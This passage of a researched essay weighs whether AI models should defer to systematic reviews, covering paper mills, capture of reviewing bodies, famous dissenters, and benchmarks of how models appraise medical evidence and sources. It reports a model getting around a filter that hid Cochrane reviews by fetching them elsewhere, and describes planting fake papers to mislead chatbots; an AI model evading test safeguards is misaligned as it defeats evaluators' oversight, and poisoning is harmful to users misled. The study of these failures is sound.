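In September more than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded the same month that the evidence for the 2009 finding had become stronger. The five said official assessments had neglected the topics they raised. The department invited public comments, and it dissolved the group in September after two environmental organisations sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees.

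The Energy Department's report has "review" in its title, which could mislead an assistant that looks only at labels. The report had no registered protocol and no stated criteria for choosing studies, so a careful rule about methods would exclude it. But the IPCC does not use a fixed search protocol either. A developer who wants to include the IPCC and exclude the Energy Department's report needs criteria that the IPCC meets, such as hundreds of authors from many countries, open rounds of outside comment and published replies to reviewers.

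On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The withdrawal doesn't alter published reports, but the IPCC loses a government that had paid for part of its work and had a say in its summaries. American scientists can still take part, because universities formed an alliance in 2025 to nominate them through organisations with observer status. But if an assistant had to follow the user's own government, it would now give an American and a German different answers to the same question about the climate.

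### What it costs to fake a study

If an assistant stopped deferring to reviewing bodies, it would rely more on individual studies, which people can also corrupt. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake research papers and sell authorship, often for hundreds or a few thousand dollars. Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 18 months, compared with every 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. At those rates, suspected paper-mill articles would increase 16-fold in six years, while the whole literature would grow by about 30%. The publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals in 2023.

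Retraction doesn't stop people from using a paper. In 2021 Hsiao and Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction. Only about 5% mentioned the retraction.

Someone who wants to influence an assistant may not need to publish in a journal. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented an eye condition and posted fake papers about it online in 2024. Several leading chatbots later described the condition to users as real, although the papers contained obvious jokes and said they were made up. No other research contradicted the papers, because the condition didn't exist, so a false claim about a well-studied drug should be harder to plant.

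How much harder depends on how the assistant weighs evidence. A forger can claim any number of patients at no extra cost, so statistical precision is no protection. Take the invented review with a log risk ratio of −0.20 and a variance of 0.01, which predicted 82 deaths per 1,000 instead of 100. A forger posts a huge fake trial with a log risk ratio of +0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. Weighted by precision alone, the combined estimate is

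(100 × −0.20 + 400 × 0.30) / 500 = +0.20

The assistant would now predict 122 deaths per 1,000 and tell patients to avoid a drug that saves lives. If it added 0.04 to the variance of any trial nobody had checked, the fake trial's weight would fall from 400 to about 24. The assistant would then predict 90 deaths per 1,000, which is still too high but would not change its original advice.

Fake studies also get into syntheses, as the fabricated ivermectin trial did. Xu and colleagues (2025) removed retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses that had included them, and the pooled effect changed direction in 8% and gained or lost statistical significance in 16%. Most of these meta-analyses therefore kept both the direction and the significance of their results, while an assistant that had relied on one of the retracted trials alone would have had no evidence left.

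### Which is cheaper to corrupt

Faking a study is much easier than capturing a review. A forger needs only one paper and can keep trying until one gets through. To corrupt a Cochrane review, a company would have to influence its authors, most of whom must be free of the company's money under Cochrane's rules, and then get the result past editors and outside reviewers. Anyone who repeated the search might still expose the corruption. Official agencies are an exception, because a government that already runs one can capture it with little extra effort.

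Distorted reviews are also easier to detect than faked trials, at least when the distortion is in the document, because reviewers publish their methods. The HPV critics published their complaint about missing trials 79 days after the review came out. The CDC's change was even easier to spot because anyone could compare the old page with the new one. Checking whether a trial took place usually requires its raw data, which investigators may refuse to share.

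Slow capture is much harder to see. If a funder pays only for reviews of questions it likes, or a faction gradually gains control over who may join, every published review may still follow its protocol perfectly. To detect this, outsiders would have to study which reviews the body never commissioned. A rule about methods has little advantage here over one that names institutions, because the reviews pass any check of their methods.

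If many assistants deferred to systematic reviews, capturing a review would become more attractive. If a billion people use assistants and one in 10,000 asks about a certain drug in a year, 100,000 people will get their answer from a single review. At present, a company that wants to reach them has to persuade many doctors, journalists and guideline committees separately. Capturing the review would cost the company no more than before, but the reward would be larger, so rules written for today's pressures might be too weak.

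Developers could reduce the reward for capturing a reviewing body by requiring two bodies with separate funding and staff to agree before an assistant treats a conclusion as settled. If each has a 5% chance of being captured on a given question, and the two risks are independent, both would be captured on only one question in 400. This requirement would have helped with vaccines and autism, where the World Health Organization and the CDC disagreed. It would help much less against fake studies, because both bodies would search the same databases and could include the same fabricated trial. For many questions, a second independent synthesis doesn't exist.

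## How often dissenters turn out to be right

When only one synthesis exists on a question, outsiders who disagree with it may be the only check on its authors. Some famous dissenters were right when nearly all the experts were wrong. Whether these cases count against training an assistant to defer to systematic reviews depends on whether a review existed at the time and what it concluded.

### Ulcers and bacteria

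For most of the twentieth century, doctors treated stomach ulcers by reducing acid. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a patient's stomach. Warren and a trainee doctor, Barry Marshall, examined 100 patients and reported in 1984 that nearly all those with ulcers carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Few specialists believed it caused the ulcers. Marshall drank a culture of it and became ill. In a trial that Marshall's team published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of patients cleared of the bacteria and 84% of those who still had them. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

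In 1984 there was no systematic review for an assistant to follow, and neither default deference nor conditional deference covers that case. An assistant would probably have relied on textbooks and recommended drugs that reduce acid. An assistant that weighed the evidence should not have recommended antibiotics in 1984 either, because the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. After the 1988 trial it could have suggested them, about six years before the panel did. When Cochrane's reviewers later pooled the randomised trials, the results supported Marshall and Warren.

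An earlier study shows the danger of trusting whichever study is largest. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and reported in 1954 that there were none. Palmer had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Two researchers had warned about such stains in 1940, in a paper that Palmer cited. An assistant that read both papers closely could have found the flaw.

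### Airborne spread of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". It held that people mainly caught the virus from droplets that soon fall to the ground, or from surfaces. But on 10 March, 61 people, one of them with symptoms, had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 53 of them turned out to have confirmed or probable COVID-19. In July the scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, to take airborne spread seriously. By the end of April 2021 the WHO's website acknowledged that the virus could stay in the air of crowded or poorly ventilated rooms.

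In March 2020, an assistant told to follow the WHO would have given people the wrong answer. The WHO's announcement was not a synthesis of the evidence, so an assistant told to follow systematic reviews would not have had to repeat it.

In March 2021 Carl Heneghan, Tom Jefferson and colleagues published a WHO-funded systematic review of the airborne spread of COVID-19. They said they could not draw firm conclusions because of the lack of live virus grown from samples. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that nobody had grown measles or tuberculosis from room air either, although both diseases spread that way. They cited other evidence, such as infections between quarantine hotel guests in neighbouring rooms who had never met.

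As with the masks review, the dispute was mainly about which kinds of evidence count. The reviewers' standard was too strict, since it would also have left doubt about how measles spreads. An assistant that deferred to them would have said nobody knew, which was too cautious but not false. Under conditional deference, the assistant could have considered the evidence from the choir and the hotels because the reviewers were uncertain. An assistant that weighed all the evidence could have been advising people to open windows by the summer of 2020.

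### Infant sleeping position

Bad advice about how babies should sleep did far more harm. A 1944 study noted that 68% of infants who died suddenly had been lying on their fronts, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). But *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) found that many books on baby care recommended that position between 1954 and 1988. The 1955 edition of Benjamin Spock's best-selling *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs, but the 1956 edition recommended their fronts. Spock later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Some authors disagreed, including one who warned in 1953 that babies could suffocate on their fronts.

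Gilbert and colleagues searched for every study that compared the sleeping positions of infants who died with those of healthy infants. They then did a cumulative meta-analysis, adding the studies in order of publication and recalculating the pooled result each time. When the two studies available by 1970 were pooled, the odds of sudden death were about three times as high for infants who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (odds ratio 2.93, confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

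Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and one of the investigators doubted his own result. No new study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, and the first overview of the evidence came out in 1988. Britain began a national campaign against putting babies to sleep on their fronts in November 1991. Sudden infant deaths fell by 50–70% in many countries that ran such campaigns.

Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude, because it assumes that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its level just after the campaign. A review in 1970 might not have changed the advice immediately. The confidence interval was wide and neither study was randomised,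 so reviewers using GRADE would probably have rated the evidence low or very low and could have written only that front sleeping "may" increase the risk. But even a weak warning would have been worth following, since putting a baby on its back has almost no downside.

In this case, a systematic review would have supported the minority. An assistant that relied on popular books would have recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. One that followed the method of a systematic review, or weighed the two studies itself, would have had reason to recommend putting them on their backs about 20 years before the British campaign.

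Advising parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts also made the danger harder to detect. The pooled odds ratio for sudden infant death with front sleeping was 2.95 in studies done before the advice changed and 6.91 in those done afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues think this is because careful parents, whose babies were already at low risk, tended to follow whatever advice was current. When experts recommended front sleeping, those parents' choices made it look safer than it was. If millions of people followed an assistant's bad advice, researchers comparing them with everybody else could underestimate the harm in the same way.

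### Heart attacks

The cardiologist Elliott Antman and colleagues found the same pattern in treatments for heart attacks. In 1992 they compared 30 years of textbook chapters and expert articles with cumulative meta-analyses of the trials available at each date. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, it took 13 years from when pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs work until more than half of the experts recommended them, even if only for specific patients. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which make clots less likely to form, the delay was 10 years.

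A meta-analysis of antiplatelet drugs appeared six years before most experts recommended them. During those years, an assistant that followed the meta-analysis would have given better advice than one that followed most experts. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, a companion paper, found that two trials of clot-dissolving drugs in 1986 and 1988, with almost 29,000 patients in total, did not change the conclusion that earlier trials had already supported.

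These comparisons have the benefit of hindsight. In early 1993 the same method would have supported magnesium, which later proved useless. Still, some experts kept recommending treatments that the pooled trials suggested were useless or harmful, so they were not simply waiting for stronger evidence.

### Why famous dissenters mislead

People remember dissenters who were right much better than dissenters who were wrong. Suppose 1,000 scientists reject the accepted view in their fields and 20 of them (2%) are right. If history books describe all 20 but only 10 of the other 980, a reader will conclude that two-thirds of dissenters are right.

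Other dissenters about the cause of ulcers have been forgotten. In the early twentieth century, long before Marshall, the American bacteriologist Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses, and advised surgeons to remove the infected tissue. Other researchers could not replicate his results. Rosenow was right that bacteria cause ulcers but wrong about which ones, so a patient who trusted him could have had several teeth removed without curing the ulcer.

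Other dissenters did great harm. From the late 1980s the biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such claims seriously, and his government delayed antiviral treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Radomski and colleagues searched the history of science for cases where researchers abandoned a better theory, and found few. Their most prominent examples are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. They argue that a good minority theory more often keeps some supporters and the field stays divided. An assistant facing a divided field has no consensus to defer to, so it should report the disagreement.

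### What studies of medical reversal count

A better estimate of how often dissenters are right would start with a complete list of disputes. The closest thing to such a list is research on medical reversals, in which a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or using an older treatment. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) classified every original article published in one leading medical journal over ten years. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to more journals and years, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* extended it to cancer journals.

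| Study | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

One reversal concerned compression stockings. Cochrane's handbook reports high-certainty evidence that they prevent symptomless clots on long flights, and national guidelines also recommended them after a stroke. But in a trial of 2,518 stroke patients, 10% of those with thigh-length stockings developed a clot in a deep vein, compared with 10.5% of those without. An assistant that applied the evidence from airline passengers to stroke patients would have been wrong. This supports the exception for people outside the population the reviewers studied.

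The shares in the table do not measure the chance that a dissenter is right, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The dissent in these studies also comes from randomised trials, not from a critic with an argument. Many of the practices were based on custom, weak studies or a plausible mechanism, so a reversal often shows that doctors were wrong but not that reviewers were.

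When systematic reviews reached a clear conclusion, they usually agreed with the trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a review on each of 415 possible reversals. Reviews confirmed 209 and refuted 19, an agreement rate of 92%, and the researchers removed the refuted ones from their list. The rest had an inconclusive review or none. Some of this agreement results from the method, because a review counted as confirming a reversal only if it included the trial. Even so, many of these trials are poor examples of dissent from a synthesis, since the synthesis later reached the same conclusion.

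Nobody seems to have counted how often a dissenter is right when a current, well-made review says otherwise.

### When switching pays

Even without knowing how often dissenters are right, a developer can work out how much the rate matters. Suppose an assistant encounters 1,000 conflicts between a review and a dissenting source, and the dissenter is right in 50. If the assistant always defers to the review, it makes 50 errors.

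Suppose another assistant tries to identify the dissenters who are right. It spots 35 of the 50 (70%) and misses 15. It also switches away from the review in 95 of the 950 cases (10%) in which the review was right. It makes 110 errors in total, more than twice as many as the assistant that always defers. Only 35 of its 130 switches (27%) are correct.

Switching reduces the number of errors only if there are fewer than 35 wrong switches. The assistant would therefore have to keep its rate of wrong switches below

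35 / 950 = 3.7%

This threshold depends heavily on how often dissenters are right. The table keeps the assistant's skill the same and changes only that number:

| Conflicts in which the dissenter is right, out of 1,000 | Errors if it always defers | Errors if it switches | Wrong-switch rate at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 110 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 7.8% |
| 300 | 300 | 160 | 30% |

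For an assistant with this skill, switching helps on balance once dissenters are right in more than one conflict in eight. That rate is quite possible where reviews are old and users cite large new trials, but unlikely where users mostly cite blog posts and small studies.

An assistant that defers conditionally could use this difference. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 conflicts involve a large, sound study that came out after the reviewers' search, and that the dissenter is right in 30 of these and in 20 of the other 900. An assistant that considers switching only in the 100 would miss 9 correct dissenters and make 7 wrong switches. Deferring in the other 900 would add 20 errors, for a total of 36, compared with 50 from always deferring and 110 from trying to spot correct dissenters in all 1,000. The advantage disappears if dissenters are right no more often in the conflicts treated as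 exceptions than in the rest.

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. In the original example, switching prevents 35 missed dissents at the price of 95 wrong switches, so it is also worthwhile if a missed dissent costs more than

95 / 35 = 2.7

times as much as a wrong switch. Infant sleeping position easily meets this condition, since missing the dissent cost lives and wrongly advising parents to put babies on their backs would have done little harm. Opening windows in 2020 probably did too. For a cancer patient who reads that chemotherapy is useless, the costs are reversed, because a wrong switch could be fatal.

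These harms are a reason for an assistant to change its advice, but not its estimate of who is right. In 1970 an assistant could honestly have told parents that the evidence was weak and that putting babies to sleep on their backs was still the safer choice.

### How to choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence:

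- **Arguments.** A novice who cannot judge the technical claims can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Smooth talkers can fake this, so Goldman treats it as a delicate test.
- **Agreement.** Other experts may support one side.
- **Appraisals.** Degrees, posts and ratings show what other experts think of someone's competence.
- **Interests.** One expert may gain from a particular answer. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors.
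- **Track record.** A novice cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Goldman thinks past success may be the novice's best evidence.

Agreement among experts is easy to misuse as a test because it is stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's support multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises an even chance to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 4 and the chance becomes 94%, but it stays at 80% if the second expert only repeats the first.

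In Goldman's notation, X(H) means that expert X believes hypothesis H. A second expert, Y, adds evidence for H only if

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is true) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and H is false)

A second person's agreement with a claim adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is right than when it is wrong. A hundred followers of a guru don't meet this condition. An assistant should therefore count independent bodies of evidence rather than the people who cite them.

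These tests would have counted against Marshall in 1984, when he was a trainee with no record of successful predictions and most specialists disagreed with him. They will sometimes fail a dissenter who is right, but far more of those who fail would be wrong. They also generally favour systematic reviews, because reviewers publish their arguments and interests and build a track record as later trials are published. A developer could keep that record for each reviewing body by comparing its past conclusions with later large trials.

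Goldman designed the tests for people who cannot judge the subject themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* observes that novices can assess either the issue or the experts, and that assessing the issue is extremely unpromising because experts have so much more training. Whether an AI assistant is a novice in this sense depends on how well it appraises trials.

### Whether deference could end inquiry early

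Even if deferring gives most users the right answer, too much agreement could stop scientists from discovering that a consensus is wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger with a mathematical model in which scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts. Once all the scientists stop using a method, they learn nothing more about it.

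Suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody yet knows the second figure. If doctors try the new treatment on 10 patients, there is about a 17% chance that four or fewer recover. If every doctor sees that result and stops using the new treatment, they won't learn that it is better. If three groups each test 10 patients before sharing results, the chance that all three get such a poor result is less than 1%.

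Zollman found that communities could be more reliable when their members saw fewer of each other's results. Stubborn scientists had a similar effect, because they kept testing a method after early failures. But when scientists were stubborn and also saw few of each other's results, they never agreed on the better method. Disagreement worked best when it lasted long enough for scientists to test the alternatives and then ended.

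Zollman's historical example was Palmer's study, which supposedly persuaded everyone to abandon the bacterial theory of ulcers. Radomski and colleagues tested this by analysing papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study. They found that hardly anyone was still working on the bacterial theory by then, so Palmer could not have ended that research. They could not find a convincing replacement example, and they think the model shows a possible danger but that its size in real science is unknown.

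The danger is also little reason for an assistant to depart from reviews when it advises patients. In Zollman's model, every use of a method produces evidence that others can see, but a patient who tries an unproven drug at home usually produces none. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, the authorities fined him, and his patients' recoveries did not change how other doctors treated ulcers.

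An assistant can therefore defer to reviews when it advises a patient and still help a researcher explore. If a scientist had asked about ulcers in 1980, the assistant could have described the old reports of bacteria, pointed out the problem with Palmer's stain and suggested an experiment. The two roles are harder to separate when a funder asks which proposals deserve money. If the assistant ranked proposals by their agreement with the latest review, a good minority theory could go untested, so for funders it should consider how much people could learn from each study as well as how likely its hypothesis is to be true.

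## Whether AI models can judge evidence well enough to overrule a review

An assistant that overrules reviews has to be right most of the time when it does, which depends on how well it can appraise studies. The most direct test is to give a model the studies the reviewers used and see whether it reaches their conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, using MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews.

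Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another, and the model must choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect (the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion) or insufficient data. The researchers kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis, so a careful reader should usually be able to reach the reviewers' answer.

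The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the Cochrane reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 matched them on 32.4%, so it was not simply remembering the reviews. Three doctors also answered 20 questions each, using the same material and taking about ten minutes per question, and even they matched the reviewers only 72% of the time on average. With so few questions, chance could explain the gap between the doctors and the best models.

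### Where the models went wrong

One question was whether survival is better when bystanders performing CPR give continuous chest compressions or when they pause for rescue breaths. A model answered "no difference" because none of the three trials had found a significant difference in survival. It had considered each trial's result separately, whereas the reviewers pooled the data and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

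Another question was about when to start HIV treatment in patients with a fungal infection. One trial found no significant difference in the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction, and another found a higher risk with early treatment. A model answered "higher". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because few patients had the reaction. Diagnosing it also takes subjective judgement, and the people doing so knew which treatment each patient had received.

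The models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose that answer, and they often confused it with "no difference". They were therefore treating a lack of good evidence as evidence of no effect, which is the mistake behind many false conflicts.

The models also matched the reviewers less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. This counts against conditional deference, which lets an assistant rely more on its own judgement when certainty is low.

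DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 92% of questions when every study agreed with their conclusion, but on only 41% when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 also labelled which studies agreed. The researchers asked it to answer each question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if the answer matched the reviewers'. If a question had only one study, that study counted as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 had already matched the reviewers. The 92% therefore partly measures whether the model gives the same answer twice. Two doctors who repeated some of the labelling agreed with DeepSeek V3 74% of the time.

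Polzak and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt that told the models to act as the author of a Cochrane review, describe each study's design and patients, and grade it on an evidence hierarchy. The prompt helped the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. One reason may be that a hierarchy ranks kinds of study, while Cochrane's reviewers mostly pool randomised trials, so nearly every study would get a similar grade, even if it had few events or unblinded assessors. Extra training on medical text didn't help and usually made the models worse.

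### How often a disagreement could be justified

MedEvidence treats Cochrane's answer as correct, so it cannot show how often a model was right to disagree. It does allow a rough upper limit. Suppose reviewers are right on 900 of 1,000 questions. A model that matches them on 62.4% disagrees with them on 376. Since the reviewers are wrong on only 100, at most

100 / 376 = 27%

of the disagreements can be justified, even if the model spots every one of the reviewers' mistakes. If an assistant overruled the reviewers whenever it disagreed, it would be wrong at least 276 times, compared with 100 times if it always deferred. For even half of its disagreements to be justified, it would have to match the reviewers on at least 80% of the questions.

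An assistant could do better by overruling reviews only when it had strong reasons. But the tested models tended not to answer "uncertain", which suggests that they were poor at judging how strong their reasons were.

### Newer models

DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* and have since tested newer models on it. Their agents had to find the evidence on the web and write a conclusion, while a filter hid the Cochrane review that answered the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier and using it to fetch the article from another database, so the researchers had to close that gap.

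To score an answer, the researchers split it into single facts and compared these with the review. Their measure of precision is

(share of facts the review supports) × (1 − share of facts the review contradicts)

Recall is the share of the reviewers' own facts that the answer covers, and the final score, called F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and does not mention three. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it covers half of the reviewers' facts, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.52.

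With the reviews hidden, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.337, the highest of the first eight systems. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers.

These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the grading model was given only each review's abstract and plain-language summary and counted true details from elsewhere as unsupported. Grading was also hard for people, since two doctors agreed on only 69% of the labels for precision. It is more worrying that between 45% and 84% of answers, depending on the system and whether it had access to the reviews, contained at least one claim that contradicted the review.

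Better searching would not solve most of this. When Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs, they found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents confidently stated "very uncertain" findings, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

### What reading the review adds

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) compared agents that had read the relevant review with agents that had not. The test used 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, too recent for most models to have seen in training. Four open-weight models searched medical databases and answered each question three times.

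| What the agent did | Answers | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the review | 639 | 2.3% |
| Found the review but did not read it | 16 | 12.5% |
| Never found the review | 114 | 29.8% |

Agents that had read the review failed only because of penalties for faulty or irrelevant citations, not because of errors about the treatment. Nobody had assigned agents to read the review or not, so the questions on which they missed it may have been harder. But when Gumus compared answers to the same question, those based on the review scored 0.32 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

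In a second test, Gumus hid the reviews and gave the agents only evidence from before the reviewers' last search. Average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57, partly because 43 of 160 runs hit a message limit before the agent had answered. Doubling the limit raised the scores of two of the three retested models by almost 0.3, but they stayed well below their scores with the reviews available.

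Without the reviews, these agents understated the certainty of the evidence more often than they overstated it. In a sample of 17 failed answers from the second test, 10 gave the evidence a lower certainty than the reviewers had, and only two overstated it. An agent that reads separate abstracts cannot easily see how firm the combined result is.

Gumus wrote the grading criteria alone, AI models did the grading, and no doctor has yet checked the grades. None of the four models was among the strongest available. The test also counts agreement with the review as success, so reading the review was almost certain to raise a model's score.

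Even so, deferring took some skill. Agents that had read the review worded its findings too strongly in 18% of their answers, for example by stating that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty. Another agent read a 2020 Cochrane review whose record pointed to newer reviews, but did not look for them. It reported low-certainty evidence, while the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment made no difference.

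Models also need skill to depart from an old conclusion. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes. When shown the new evidence, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the changes. It gave a clinically correct answer for 92% but adopted every part of the change for only 78%, so more than half of its incomplete answers were still clinically correct.

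Smaller models had more trouble. When a new recommendation replaced an old one outright, Qwen3-4B recognised the change 94.5% of the time but fully adopted it only 41%. Common faults across all kinds of change included leaving out an important condition and misstating how strong a recommendation was. Telling the model to put the revised evidence first made it less likely to repeat outdated advice, but did not clearly increase how often it fully adopted a change.

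### Which sources models favour

If a model cannot reliably judge what a study found, its answer may depend on who published the claim or how often the claim appears. In 2024 Wan and colleagues studied which evidence affects models' answers and found that a text's relevance to the question mattered more than whether it was written in a scientific style. They did not study whether the source's identity mattered.

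Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how sources affect which of two conflicting claims 13 open-weight models choose. They made pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events, with the two tables disagreeing on one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were fictional government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. The models could not already know the right answer, so any consistent change in their choices when a source was added had to come from the source.

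The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose answer A when neither table had a source. They then added sources and measured again:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model chooses A over B 55% of the time without sources, and 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer because of its position.

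Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An academic title helped only slightly.

This ranking is sensible when a model has no other information, since a civil registry is more likely than a stranger to have the right date of birth. The experiment doesn't show that a model would favour a government source over good evidence. But a model that simply favours official sources could have been misled when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on vaccines and autism.

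Developers cannot reliably learn which sources a model favors by asking it. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, their answers significantly contradicted their earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### Repeating a claim

The researchers could reverse the ranking by repeating a claim from a weaker source. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

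| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
| One table that named both users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

Adding a second user's name to a table made little difference, but repeating the table made a large difference, even when both copies came from the same user. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported the claim. By Goldman's test for agreement among experts, a second copy from the same user adds no evidence.

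Repetition could easily affect an assistant's answers to questions about health. If a university announced a surprising trial result and 20 websites copied the announcement, an assistant searching the web could find many copies of that result and a single systematic review. A rule to follow the review would protect the user, as long as the assistant applied it.

The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. These instructions reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

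Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They left the first copy, called the teacher, unchanged and trained the second, called the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The teacher's input never repeated a table. The first term therefore keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second trains the student to give the same answers when a table appears twice.

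The researchers tested the trained model with a prompt that asked it to consider credibility. When a government claim conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model's ordinary preference for the government claim fell only from 29.6 to 21.5. The model had been trained on newspapers and individuals but was tested on governments and social media, so the training carried over to other kinds of sources.

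However, the student copies the teacher's preferences whether or not they are good. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can be captured and that no single ranking of sources suits every question. They tested only multiple-choice answers given without reasoning, so a model that reasons through a problem may behave differently.

### What users and documents can change

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on everyday knowledge and maths questions to which they might already know the answers. The researchers added right or wrong claims attributed to the user or to a document.

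Each model answered two sets of questions. In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, documents influenced the answer more than users did. Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant, increased this preference for documents. But the preference almost disappeared when the claims were specific to the question instead of following a simple template. A user who argues well may therefore sway a model about as much as a document does.

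Most models accepted outside claims too readily. When a model's own answer was wrong and the claim was right, the model adopted the claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the questions. When its answer was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

The researchers then trained two models on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

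| Outside claims | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 10.7% | 51.7% |

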